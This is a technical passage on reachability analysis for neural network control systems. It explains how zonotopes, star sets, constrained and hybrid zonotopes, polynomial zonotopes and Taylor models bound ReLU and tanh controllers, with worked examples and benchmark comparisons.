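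One can run interval and zonotope propagation side by side and take the tighter bounds for each neuron. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan et al., 2022) proves that if a box is known to contain the true values but does not contain the whole zonotope, using the box can always make the next ReLU step strictly tighter. For example, if p − q feeds another ReLU, the zonotope alone gives l = −0.3 and u = 0.3, and hence a new generator of size 0.075. The tighter interval bounds of ±0.2 reduce that size to 0.05.

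DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its ends outward, so the proof holds for floating-point arithmetic. On an image classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons, trained to be robust, it verified 97 percent of the tested images when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. It took 133 seconds per image on average.

### Sigmoid and tanh

For a smooth S-shaped function f, the same construction uses a smaller slope. DeepZ takes λ as the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u). The slope of such a function is never smaller inside the interval than at both ends, so f(z) − λz never decreases between l and u. It therefore stays between its values at the two ends, which gives

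f(z) = λz + μ₁ + μ₂β

μ₁ = (f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))/2

μ₂ = (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))/2

with β again between −1 and 1. Unlike the ReLU step, this one adds no impossible values to the neuron's own range, which stays exactly f(l) to f(u).

Keeping the output range exact makes the new generator larger. For tanh on the interval from −1 to 1, the slope at the ends is 0.42 and the new generator has size 0.342. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, give a more general rule for differentiable functions, which uses the slope of the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Here that slope is 0.762, and the new generator has size 0.082. The output range grows from ±0.762 to ±0.843, but much more of it depends on the original coefficients and can cancel later. As the example shows, DeepZ's formulas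 minimise the size of the new generator for tanh only if the output range has to stay exact. Singh and colleagues include this condition in their theorem, but the 2023 paper leaves it out when it describes the formulas for sigmoid and tanh as minimising the generator's size.

Goubault and Putot's *RINO* builds sigmoid and tanh from the exponential function and passes zonotopes through each elementary operation of both the network and the plant. It also computes inner approximations, which are ranges the system is certain to reach, so the true range lies between the inner and outer ones. After 75 steps of the discrete-time Mountain Car problem with a sigmoid controller, the outer range of the position was 0.188 wide and the inner one 0.095, so the outer range was at most about twice as wide as the true one. The outer range of the follower's position after five seconds of a cruise-control problem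 was at most 36 percent wider than the true range.

### Forward zonotopes and backward relaxation

DeepZ moves a set forward through the network, while CROWN starts from an output and substitutes linear bounds backward, but the two are closely related. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN that uses two parallel lines for each unstable ReLU. DeepZ uses the same two lines. Multiplying the resulting matrices from front to back or from back to front gives the same product, so DeepZ and Fast-Lin should find the same bounds. In Singh and colleagues' tests on a network with 610 hidden neurons, the two were equally precise, and DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. Jordan and colleagues prove that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope matches the bounds from a dual method by Kolter and Wong.

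CROWN is often tighter because its lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. The earlier network F = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, shows the difference. Writing x = α, the zonotope method keeps the first term as 1 + α. It replaces the second with 0.5α + 0.25 + 0.25β, which gives

F = 0.75 + 0.5α − 0.25β

This ranges from 0 to 1.5, versus −1 to 2 for intervals and the exact 0 to 1 for CROWN. CROWN's upper bound uses x as the line below the subtracted ReLU, whereas the zonotope has to use x/2. *SoK* rates zonotopes as efficient as methods with adjustable lines, but slightly less tight.

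If all n neurons in each of m layers are unstable, each layer adds n generators to the zonotope, and the total work grows as m²n³, as it does for CROWN. When few neurons are unstable, few generators are added, and the forward pass needs much less work.

A backward method such as CROWN can also take a zonotope as its input set without propagating zonotopes through the layers, since it needs only the set's support function. Equivalently, one can prepend a linear layer that computes x = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ and run CROWN over the box of coefficients. A tool can therefore use zonotopes for the plant and CROWN for the network.

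It then has to turn CROWN's two linear functions back into a set for the next step. One way is to average the two functions and add a generator half the size of the largest gap between them. For F, the bounds 1 and (x + 1)/2 become 0.75 + 0.25α + 0.5β, which again ranges from 0 to 1.5. Storing 0.5 + 0.5β instead would keep the exact range but lose all connection between F and x.

The forward pass produces a set in the right form without this conversion. Trapiello and colleagues write its result as

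u = c_u + Gα + Hβ

Here α holds the coefficients of the state set, and β holds the new coefficients from the activation functions. Gα describes how the control varies with the state, and the plant step can use this dependence directly because the state has the same α.

In ZonoDual, Jordan and colleagues combine zonotopes with a dual method that bounds a network by solving a separate problem for each layer and adjusting penalties for mismatches between layers. Each layer's problem needs a set that contains the layer's possible values. Earlier methods used boxes, which allow each neuron to be handled separately. Zonotopes are tighter, but they make even the problem for a single layer NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

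ZonoDual avoids this problem by grouping the neurons, for example in pairs. The projection of a zonotope onto two coordinates is a polygon with at most two corners per generator. The optimum lies at a corner, at a point where the polygon crosses an axis, or at the origin, and the method can list these points quickly. On image classifiers, it gave tighter bounds in less time than the usual linear-programming relaxation.

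### Checking safety and containment

By the support function formula, a zonotope avoids the unsafe region a·x ≥ b exactly when a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₖ| < b. Checking that a zonotope lies inside a polytope goal requires one such test per face. Checking whether a single point lies in a zonotope requires a linear program to find coefficients between −1 and 1 that produce the point.

Testing whether one zonotope lies inside another is much harder. An analyst may use this test to prove that a system stays in a region forever, by showing that the next reachable set lies inside the current one. In *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, Kulmburg and Althoff prove that the problem is co-NP-complete and remains hard even if the inner zonotope is a cube. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. It is easy to confirm that containment fails, given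 a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one. The obvious way to prove containment is to check every corner of the inner zonotope, but k generators can give up to 2ᵏ corners.

The problem is closely connected to neural networks themselves. For two zonotopes centred at the origin, with generators gᵢ (inner) and hⱼ (outer), containment means that the inner support function never exceeds the outer one. In other words, the function

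D(a) = Σᵢ |a·gᵢ| − Σⱼ |a·hⱼ|

is never positive. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), D is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and input a. Containment fails exactly when this network has a positive output somewhere. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this link to study how the difficulty grows with dimension. For a fixed dimension, the problem takes polynomial time, but the exponent rises with the dimension. They prove that this is essentially unavoidable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

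In practice, tools use a test that can confirm containment but may fail to detect it. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) formulates such tests as linear programs. Let G₁ and G₂ be the generator matrices of the inner and outer zonotopes, and suppose the two share a centre. A linear program can search for a matrix Γ that expresses each inner generator as a combination of the outer ones, so that G₁ = G₂Γ, with the absolute values in each row of Γ adding up to at most 1. A point G₁α in the inner zonotope, measured from the centre, then equals G₂(Γα). Since the entries of α lie between −1 and 1, so do those of Γα, and the point lies in the outer zonotope.

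Kulmburg and Althoff compared this test with a numerical search for a point outside the outer zonotope. The linear program was faster only when containment held, so they suggest running both in parallel. Exact methods soon became impractical as the dimension grew. With twice as many generators as dimensions, listing the faces would have needed about 800 gigabytes of memory beyond ten dimensions. Checking the corners took 120 seconds in six dimensions, while the search took less than 20 seconds.

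The largest factor by which the inner zonotope can grow and still fit is also hard to approximate. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to it in time polynomial in both the problem size and the accuracy, and *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024) shows that this holds even for zonotopes of order 2. In *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that finds the factor to within a multiple of √(d/log d) in d dimensions, the best guarantee they know of for two zonotopes. This difficulty does not arise in most safety proofs, because goal regions in control problems are usually boxes or polytopes with few faces.

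### Convexity and symmetry

A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre c. If it contains c + v, it also contains c − v, because every coefficient can take the opposite sign. Reachable sets of neural controllers are often neither convex nor symmetric.

For example, one of the two neurons p = ReLU(d) and q = ReLU(−d) is always zero, so the true pairs (p, q) form an L made of two line segments, from (0.2, 0) to the origin and on to (0, 0.2). The L has no area, but any convex set around it must include the triangle between the three points, which has an area of 0.02. Zonotopes are also centrally symmetric, and a convex set with this symmetry has at least twice the area of any triangle it contains, so a zonotope around the L has an area of at least 0.04. The zonotope from the ReLU step has an area of 0.05. The square from interval arithmetic has the minimum area of 0.04, although it gave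 the looser bound on p + q.

Symmetry also makes zonotopes poorly suited to intersections. Cutting a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle with half the area, but the smallest zonotopes that enclose this triangle have the same area as the original square. Such cuts occur when a plant switches modes at a boundary, when an observer uses a new measurement, and when a verifier splits a set at the kink of a ReLU. Constrained zonotopes, which some set-based observers use, can represent these pieces exactly.

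## Polytopes and unions of polytopes

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Over any set of states where no neuron switches, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so it maps a polytope to another polytope. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary in the state space. A later neuron's boundary is flat within each piece formed by the boundaries of earlier layers, but it can bend between pieces. Together, these boundaries divide an input polytope into smaller polytopes. The network maps each of these to a polytope, so the exact image is a union of polytopes.

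The L-shaped set from the zonotope example is a simple union of polytopes. It contains the pairs (p, q) with p = ReLU(d), q = ReLU(−d) and d between −0.2 and 0.2. Cutting it at d = 0 gives two line segments, one for each arm of the L.

N neurons have 2^N possible on-off patterns, but usually only a few occur. In the example, p and q are never both positive. The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. N straight lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 pieces, so a single layer of 40 neurons with two inputs produces at most 821 pieces, although there are about a trillion patterns. With six inputs, the limit is 4.6 million. Deeper networks can exceed these limits because their boundaries bend. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) reports 829 pieces for a network with two inputs and 40 neurons in three layers.

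### Star sets

NNV, a verification tool for neural networks and the systems they control, stores each polytope as a star set:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ : Cα ≤ h }

A zonotope is a star set whose inequalities only keep each αᵢ between −1 and 1. A star set's faces come from the cuts the network makes, whereas in Reach-LP the user picks the directions of the polytope's faces in advance.

To pass a star set exactly through a layer, the algorithm works as follows:

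1. Apply the weights to the centre and the generators. The inequalities do not change.
2. For each neuron, find the smallest and largest value of its input z over the star.
3. If z is never negative, leave that coordinate alone. If z is never positive, set it to zero.
4. If z can have either sign, make two copies of the star. Add z ≥ 0 to one copy and leave its coordinate alone. Add z ≤ 0 to the other and set its coordinate to zero.

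Every copy then goes on to the next neuron, so N unstable neurons can produce up to 2^N stars. The neurons p and q produce only two, because the first neuron splits the star at d = 0, which fixes the sign of −d in each half, and the second neuron then causes no split. In both halves p − q equals d, which gives the exact range of ±0.2, compared with ±0.3 from the zonotope method.

Step 2 takes more work for a star than for a zonotope, where it needs only a sum of absolute values. A star's inequalities link its coefficients, so finding the exact bounds requires solving two linear programs for every neuron in every star. Faster methods such as CROWN can compute looser bounds instead. The result is still exact with looser bounds, but the algorithm may create empty pieces.

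The approximate version never splits. For an unstable neuron with input between l and u, it adds a coefficient for the output s and three inequalities:

s ≥ 0,  s ≥ z,  s ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The star set's constraints describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU graph over [l, u]. Its area is −lu/2, half that of the parallelogram in DeepZ. CROWN uses the same upper line but only one lower line, whereas the star set keeps both lower sides of the triangle.

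For p and q, the single star gives a triangle of area 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the zonotope. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the L, and the star's ranges for p, p + q and p − q are all exact.

A second layer shows what any single convex set loses. Suppose it computes

m = p + q − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p)

The value of m is twice the smaller of p and q. One of them is always zero, so m is always zero, and exact splitting gives this result. But the triangle around the L contains the point p = q = 0.1, where m is 0.2. At p = q = 0, the relaxed neurons in the second layer can both output 0.1, which makes m = −0.2. The single star therefore returns a range of ±0.2 for m. Even the tightest convex set after the first layer would allow m to reach 0.2.

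### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope keeps the coefficients of a zonotope between −1 and 1 but also requires them to satisfy linear equations:

{ c + Gξ : every ξᵢ is between −1 and 1, and Aξ = b }

Every such set is a bounded convex polytope, and every bounded convex polytope can take this form. The trick is to turn an inequality into an equation with one more coefficient. Suppose a cut keeps only the part of a zonotope where a·x ≤ t. The slack t − a·x is largest where a·x is smallest, so its largest value is

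D = t − a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₖ|

Any slack from 0 to D equals D(1 + ξ′)/2 for some new coefficient ξ′ between −1 and 1. The equation

a·(c + Gξ) + D(1 + ξ′)/2 = t

therefore has an allowed ξ′ exactly when a·x ≤ t. The new coefficient has a zero generator, so it constrains the points without moving them.

Cutting the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates along its diagonal, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, gives D = 2 and the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ′ = −1. This represents the remaining triangle exactly, whereas the smallest zonotope containing the triangle has the same area as the whole square. One can represent any other polytope by starting with a box around it and adding one equation per face.

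Linear maps and Minkowski sums work for constrained zonotopes as they do for zonotopes. To intersect two constrained zonotopes, one keeps both lists of coefficients and adds equations that make the two sets produce the same point. To check whether the result is empty, one solves a linear program for the solution of the equations whose largest coefficient in absolute value is as small as possible. If that value exceeds 1, the set is empty. One linear program is therefore enough to check whether a constrained zonotope intersects a convex polytope of unsafe states.

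Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use constrained zonotopes to analyse a linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with a ReLU controller. Their exact method, Reach-CZ, splits the state set at unstable neurons, as the star method does. Within each piece, the state and the control are linear functions of the same coefficients, so the method can add Ax and Bu coefficient by coefficient to get the exact next set for that piece. Each piece can split again at the next step, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially over time.

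Reach-CZ-Approx keeps a single constrained zonotope and uses the triangle for each unstable neuron. Each one adds three equations and four coefficients, one for the neuron's output and three for the slacks of the triangle's sides.

Zhang and Xu tested both methods on the point mass with the network Everett and colleagues used in their tests. The initial position was between 2.5 and 3, the initial velocity was within ±0.25, and the analysis covered five steps.

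| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess size at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-CZ | 1.214 | 0 |
| Reach-CZ-Approx | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 | 330 |
| Reach-LP with splitting | 0.891 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 2,048.89 | 11 |

The paper describes the excess as a ratio of set sizes but gives no unit. The values for Reach-SDP and Reach-LP with splitting are close to the area ratios of 206 and 19.87 that Everett and colleagues reported, so 0.8 probably means a set 80 percent larger than the exact one. Both new methods proved that the system avoids an unsafe region that the Reach-LP and Reach-SDP sets touched.

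Part of the improvement comes from never re-enclosing the set. A constrained zonotope keeps all its coefficients from step to step, so with a linear plant there is no wrapping effect, and the triangle relaxations are the only source of error. But the set's representation grows at every step, and so do the linear programs needed to bound the neurons.

For a nonlinear plant, Zhang and Xu linearise the dynamics around a point and add a set that bounds the remainder, so even the splitting method gives an over-approximation. They tested this over two steps on an oscillator with a cubic term.

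### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores a union of constrained zonotopes as a single set, whereas a list of them repeats much of the same information in every piece. It has the same form as a constrained zonotope, except that some coefficients are binary (−1 or 1). Fixing the binary coefficients leaves a constrained zonotope, so k binary coefficients can describe up to 2^k pieces. Some combinations of values leave the equations with no solution and add nothing to the set.

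The initial set in Zhang and Xu (2022), *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, is a union of two separate squares. The position is 2.5 + 0.25b + 0.2ξ₁ and the velocity is 0.2ξ₂. The binary coefficient b selects either the square centred at position 2.25 or the one centred at 2.75.

A binary coefficient can also record whether a neuron is on. Ortiz and colleagues derive the encoding for a neuron with input z between −a and a and output s. They start from a parallelogram:

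z = (a/2)(ξ₁ + ξ₂)

s = (a/2)(1 + ξ₁)

Its corners are (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), and the ReLU graph runs along two of its sides. If one shifts a copy of the parallelogram by −a in both coordinates, the copy meets the original only along the flat part of the graph. A copy shifted by a in z alone meets it only along the sloping part. One binary coefficient b selects between the two copies:

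z = (a/2)(ξ₃ + ξ₄) + ab

s = (a/2)(ξ₃ + b)

Both descriptions must give the same point, which leads to two equations:

ξ₁ + ξ₂ = ξ₃ + ξ₄ + 2b

1 + ξ₁ = ξ₃ + b

If b = 1, the second equation gives ξ₃ = ξ₁, and the first becomes ξ₂ = ξ₄ + 2. Since the coefficients lie between −1 and 1, ξ₂ must be 1 and ξ₄ must be −1. Then z and s both equal (a/2)(1 + ξ₁), so the neuron is on. If b = −1, the second equation becomes ξ₃ = ξ₁ + 2, so ξ₁ must be −1. Then s = 0 and z = (a/2)(ξ₂ − 1), which lies between −a and 0, so the neuron is off.

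If b could take any value from −1 to 1, the equations would have a solution exactly when ξ₁ ≤ ξ₂. This condition reduces the parallelogram to the triangle with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0) and (a, a). The exact graph and the triangle relaxation therefore have the same equations and differ only in whether b is binary. The interval [−a, a] must contain every input the neuron can receive. Making a larger than necessary enlarges the triangle but does not change the exact set.

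Each neuron thus needs four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and two equations. A third equation sets z equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. A network of N neurons therefore takes 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N equations, plus the generators that describe its input. The result is the graph of the controller, the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = network(x).

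To advance the loop by one step, the method restricts x in the graph to the current reachable set and then applies x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). With n state variables, each step adds 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and n + 3N equations, so storage grows linearly with the number of steps. The reachable sets are exact. The method computes the graph only once, whereas a star method passes every new state set through the network.

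The number of binary generators depends heavily on the encoding. Zhang and Xu's hybrid-zonotope method cuts the set at each unstable neuron and stores the union of the two halves. Each half keeps its own copy of the earlier binary generators, and the union adds one more, so N unstable neurons can produce 2^N − 1 binary generators. For 12 neurons that is up to 4,095, compared with 12 in the graph encoding.

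Ortiz and colleagues tested their method on the point mass, using a 12-neuron controller trained to imitate an optimisation-based one. The initial set was the same as in the Reach-CZ test. By their formulas, the set after five steps has 242 continuous generators, 60 binary generators and 190 equations. The 60 binary coefficients have about 10^18 combinations, but only eight satisfied the equations, each corresponding to a different sequence of linear control laws. The method can also store the states at all time steps in one set with shared coefficients, which shows the part of the initial square that leads to each sequence.

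### Where the exponential cost goes

To check safety, one tests whether the intersection of the reachable and unsafe sets is empty. For hybrid zonotopes, this test is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to discrete values, here −1 and 1. Such programs are NP-hard in general. Finding the smallest box around an n-dimensional set requires solving 2n of them, and checking that the point mass ends inside its goal set also requires solving a mixed-integer program.

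Building the set no longer requires exponential computation, but querying it does. No representation is likely to avoid exponential computation entirely, because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Leaving the splitting to a mixed-integer solver can still save a lot of time, because exact splitting constructs every piece before checking any property. The solver typically starts by letting all the binary coefficients vary continuously, which replaces every neuron by its triangle relaxation. If the relaxed set does not intersect the unsafe set, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the solver picks a neuron, tries it as on and as off, and drops any case with no solution. The number of splits may range from zero for an easy property to exponentially many for a hard one.

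Zhang and Xu compared their hybrid method, Reach-HZ, with Reach-CZ on the point mass, starting from the two separate squares. Computing two steps exactly took 0.146 seconds with Reach-HZ and 0.312 with Reach-CZ. Checking the sets against a star-shaped unsafe region took 0.016 seconds as a mixed-integer program and 0.063 as a series of linear programs. The two checks ran on different commercial solvers, which may explain some of that difference.

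They also computed a single step for a plant with four state variables:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-HZ | 0.062 | 0 |
| Reach-CZ | 0.110 | 0 |
| Reach-HZ with relaxed binary coefficients | 0.079 | 0.08 |
| Reach-CZ-Approx | 0.047 | 0.20 |

Relaxation saved little or no time on such a small problem. These results do not show how the exact methods would perform over dozens of steps or with hundreds of unstable neurons.

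The paper states as a theorem that relaxing every binary coefficient in these reachable sets gives the convex hull of the exact set. This is true for a single unstable neuron, but the earlier quantity m is a counterexample for deeper networks. The exact set for m contains only 0, but the relaxed set after the first layer contains p = q = 0.1, so the relaxed set for m includes 0.2. Relaxation always gives a sound over-approximation, though it may not be the tightest convex one.

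These point-mass tests include neither disturbances nor sensor noise, though both are easy to add in principle. A bounded disturbance enters through an exact Minkowski sum, and sensor noise v requires applying the controller's graph to x + v instead of x. But noise widens the range of inputs the network can receive, which tends to make more neurons unstable and so adds cases to the safety check.

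### Backward reachable sets

A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system reaches a given target after a given number of steps. If the target is the unsafe set, the system is safe as long as none of its backward reachable sets intersects the initial set.

The controller's graph stores states and controls as pairs, so it can be used to run the network backwards even though many states can lead to the same control. For a forward step, one restricts the current state and reads off the next one; for a backward step, one restricts the next state to the target and reads off the current one. With hybrid zonotopes, both steps are exact for linear plants with ReLU controllers.

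In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) extend this to nonlinear plants. They enclose the curve of each nonlinear term in a chain of polytopes, which they represent as a hybrid zonotope. They compare two ways to build the chain. With ten breakpoints, both need nine binary generators per term. The first, based on special ordered sets, needs 22 continuous generators and 14 equations, and its error margin is the same everywhere. The second, OVERT, needs 36 continuous generators and 20 equations but usually fits more closely because its margin varies along the curve.

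Smooth activation functions work the same way but need more binary generators than ReLU. With seven breakpoints, each tanh neuron takes six instead of one.

Their test plant was an oscillator with a cubic term:

x₁(t+1) = x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂(t+1) = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u

The controller had 15 ReLU neurons, and the target was a square of side 0.1 centred at (1, 1). The number of generators and equations grew linearly over eight backward steps. The first sets were loose because the bounds on x₁³ had to cover the whole permitted range of x₁, from −2 to 1.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a box around each computed backward set, built tighter bounds within that box, and ran the computation again. In the five-step test, one refinement gave essentially all the improvement, and further rounds took more time without reducing the error.

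An over-approximated backward set can prove that a system avoids a target, but not that it reaches one, because some states in the set may miss the target. Proving that the system reaches the target requires an under-approximation, which contains only states that are guaranteed to reach it.

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use under-approximations to design a controller. They compute a sequence of zonotopes along a planned trajectory. From any state in one zonotope, some permitted control takes the system into the next for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. They then train a network to steer the system through the sequence. The zonotopes guarantee that a suitable control exists, but not that the network will output one, so they check the trained controller statistically with conformal prediction.

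### Recurrent controllers

The controllers considered so far compute each control from the current measurement alone. A recurrent network also has a memory, because each layer receives its own previous output:

h(t) = ReLU(W₁h(t−1) + W₂ · input(t) + constant)

The reachable set must therefore cover the memory as well as the state. It must also preserve the relation between them, because both depend on the same initial state. One approach is to unroll the network into an ordinary one with a copy of every layer for each time step, but the unrolled network soon becomes very large.

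*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids unrolling by storing each layer's possible outputs as a hybrid zonotope. Later sets reuse the coefficients of earlier ones, so the method can pair the old memory with the new input without combining values from different initial states. The result is a set of pairs (x(1), x(t)), which gives both forward and backward reachable sets.

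If the network has Nₜ unstable neurons in total up to step t, the set needs 4Nₜ continuous generators, Nₜ binary generators and 3Nₜ equations, in addition to those of the state domain. Finding exact ranges would require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so the method uses CROWN to bound the ranges instead. The final set is still exact, but a loose range can add a binary generator for a neuron that never switches.

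The main experiment involved two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables, two control forces and a time step of 0.1 seconds. One recurrent network with four memory units modelled the carts, and another with eight units controlled them. Steps 2 to 5 had 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable neurons respectively, so the exact set at step 5 was a union of at most 2⁹ = 512 polytopes. Relaxing all but two of the neurons gave larger sets that contained the exact ones.

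Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and computed the initial states that would enter it at step 5, along with the trajectories leading there. They generally prefer forward sets for proving safety, because forward analysis can start from a small initial set, which leaves fewer neurons unstable than the whole state domain that backward analysis needs. Backward sets are more useful after a proof has failed, because they show which initial states lead to the unsafe region.

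This method also models the plant with a neural network. The exact sets describe how the two networks behave together and may leave out states the real carts can reach. A guarantee for the carts would also need a bound on the plant network's error, which could be treated as a disturbance in the loop.

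## Curved sets: polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Unions of polytopes can represent reachable sets exactly for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, because both map flat-sided pieces to flat-sided pieces. But most vehicles and robots are nonlinear, and a nonlinear plant curves the sets. For example, a car that drives ten metres with an uncertain heading ends up somewhere on an arc, which no finite number of polytopes can match exactly.

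If a plant leaves x₁ unchanged and sets x₂ to x₁², and x₁ = a starts between −1 and 1, the next state is (a, a²). The reachable set is therefore a piece of a parabola and has no area. Its convex hull fills the region between the curve and the line x₂ = 1, which has an area of 4/3. The hull contains (0, 0.5), which the plant cannot reach because x₂ is always 0 when x₁ is 0. An obstacle at that point would make it impossible to prove the system safe using a convex set.

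The extra states also make later steps less accurate. If the next step computes x₂ − x₁², the result is always 0 on the curve, but it ranges from 0 to 1 over the convex hull and from −1 to 1 over the smallest box.

Cutting the range of a into k equal pieces and taking the hull of each divides the total area by k². But cutting each of six uncertain variables into ten pieces gives a million sets to propagate, so it is often better to use a curved set.

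### Polynomial zonotopes

In an ordinary zonotope, each coefficient multiplies one generator. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of coefficients:

{ c + Σᵢ (α₁^e₁ᵢ · … · αₚ^eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ is between −1 and 1 }

The gᵢ are the dependent generators, and the exponents e are whole numbers. The same αₖ can appear in many terms. The hⱼ are the independent generators, each with its own βⱼ that appears nowhere else. For the parabola, the centre is 0 and the dependent generators are (1, 0), multiplied by α, and (0, 1), multiplied by α². A larger example from Kochdumper and Althoff is

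(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0)

Without the term in α₁³α₂, this would be an ordinary zonotope.

Polynomial maps of the dependent part can be computed exactly by substituting the expression for the set into the polynomial and multiplying out, which gives products of powers of the same α's. For the parabola, x₂ − x₁² becomes α² − α² = 0, which is correct. The terms cancel only if the program records that both contain the same α, so each α has an identification number.

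When a polynomial map produces terms that contain β, the factors of the independent generators, the standard algorithm encloses those terms in a zonotope. This is faster than keeping the terms, but it adds states that are not in the exact image. Treating every β as another α makes the map exact but produces many more terms.

Every bounded polytope is also a polynomial zonotope, because it can be built from its corners by repeatedly taking convex hulls. The convex hull of two convex sets consists of the points ½(1 + λ)s₁ + ½(1 − λ)s₂, where s₁ is in the first set, s₂ is in the second, and λ is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. If both sets are polynomial zonotopes, multiplying out this expression gives another polynomial zonotope.

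Adding polynomial equations on the coefficients gives a constrained polynomial zonotope. The L-shaped set from the ReLU example is

p = 0.1 + 0.1α₁, q = 0.1 + 0.1α₂, with α₁ + α₂ + α₁α₂ = −1

The equation is the same as (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂) = 0, so p or q must be zero. Zhang and colleagues use constrained polynomial zonotopes in their data-driven method, which multiplies a set of possible plant models by a set of states. Unlike constrained zonotopes, constrained polynomial zonotopes can represent this product exactly, so the multiplication adds no error. The result still covers every model that fits the data, so it can be larger than the real plant's reachable set.

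### Fitting a polynomial to each activation function

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are not polynomials, so Kochdumper and colleagues replace each one with a quadratic function and account for the error. Their algorithm treats a layer as follows:

1. Apply the weights and constants to the set, which is exact.
2. Bound the input z of each neuron by an interval from l to u.
3. Fit a quadratic g(z) to the activation function on that interval.
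4. Substitute the set into g.
5. Find the smallest and largest difference between the activation function and g. Shift the centre by the midpoint of these two values, and add an independent generator equal to half the gap between them.

For an unstable ReLU, the usual choice is g(z) = u((z − l)/(u − l))². This curve touches the ReLU graph with zero slope at z = l and meets it again at z = u. On the interval from −1 to 1, it is (z + 1)²/4, which lies above ReLU by at most 0.25. The new generator therefore has size 0.125, half the size of the one DeepZ adds when it bounds ReLU between parallel lines.

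The formula is inaccurate when the interval is lopsided. On the interval from −1 to 9, for example, its error ranges over 1.87, compared with 0.9 for the parallel lines. The paper suggests running several fits and keeping the one with the smallest error.

The neurons p = ReLU(d) and q = ReLU(−d), with d = 0.2α, show the effect on a set. The quadratic fit gives

p = 0.025 + 0.1α + 0.05α² + 0.025β₁

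q = 0.025 − 0.1α + 0.05α² + 0.025β₂

In the curved set, p − q ranges over ±0.25, compared with ±0.3 in the zonotope and a true range of ±0.2. The curved set has an area of 0.0225, less than half the zonotope's 0.05. The star set's triangle is slightly smaller, at 0.02, because a smooth curve cannot follow the sharp corner of the L.

For sigmoid and tanh, a polynomial fitted by least squares to ten sample points usually works better than a Taylor expansion. To bound the error, the algorithm evaluates the difference between the activation function and the polynomial on a fine grid. It uses limits on the slopes of both functions to choose a grid spacing at which the difference changes by at most 0.001 between neighbouring points, then widens the error bounds by that amount.

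### Measured results in 2022

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method's running times with published times for other tools on problems where the controller must reach a goal or avoid an unsafe region. The table shows five of these problems, with the fastest other tool on each.

| Problem | State variables | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | ReLU | 7 s | JuliaReach, 29 s |
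| Unicycle | 3 | ReLU | 3 s | JuliaReach, 93 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | ReLU | 2 s | JuliaReach, 1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | tanh | 2 s | POLAR, 312 s |
| B2 | 2 | tanh | Not proved | POLAR, 3 s |

The other tools' times come from earlier papers, which used their own tuned settings and possibly different computers. Small differences mean little, but hardware is unlikely to explain a factor of 150. The method failed on B2, so it was not tighter in every case.

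On networks without a plant, the method was about as fast as the best competition entries for some properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. It used quadratic fits in the first two of six hidden layers and linear fits in the rest, because linear fits do not multiply the number of dependent generators.

These are results from 2022. Kochdumper and colleagues built the method into CORA, which still used polynomial zonotopes in the 2026 tool comparison.

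### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes a function on a given box by a polynomial p and an error interval I, such that the function's value at every x in the box lies in p(x) + I. Adding two Taylor models means adding their polynomials and their intervals. Multiplying them creates higher powers, and the tool moves the terms above a chosen degree into the interval.

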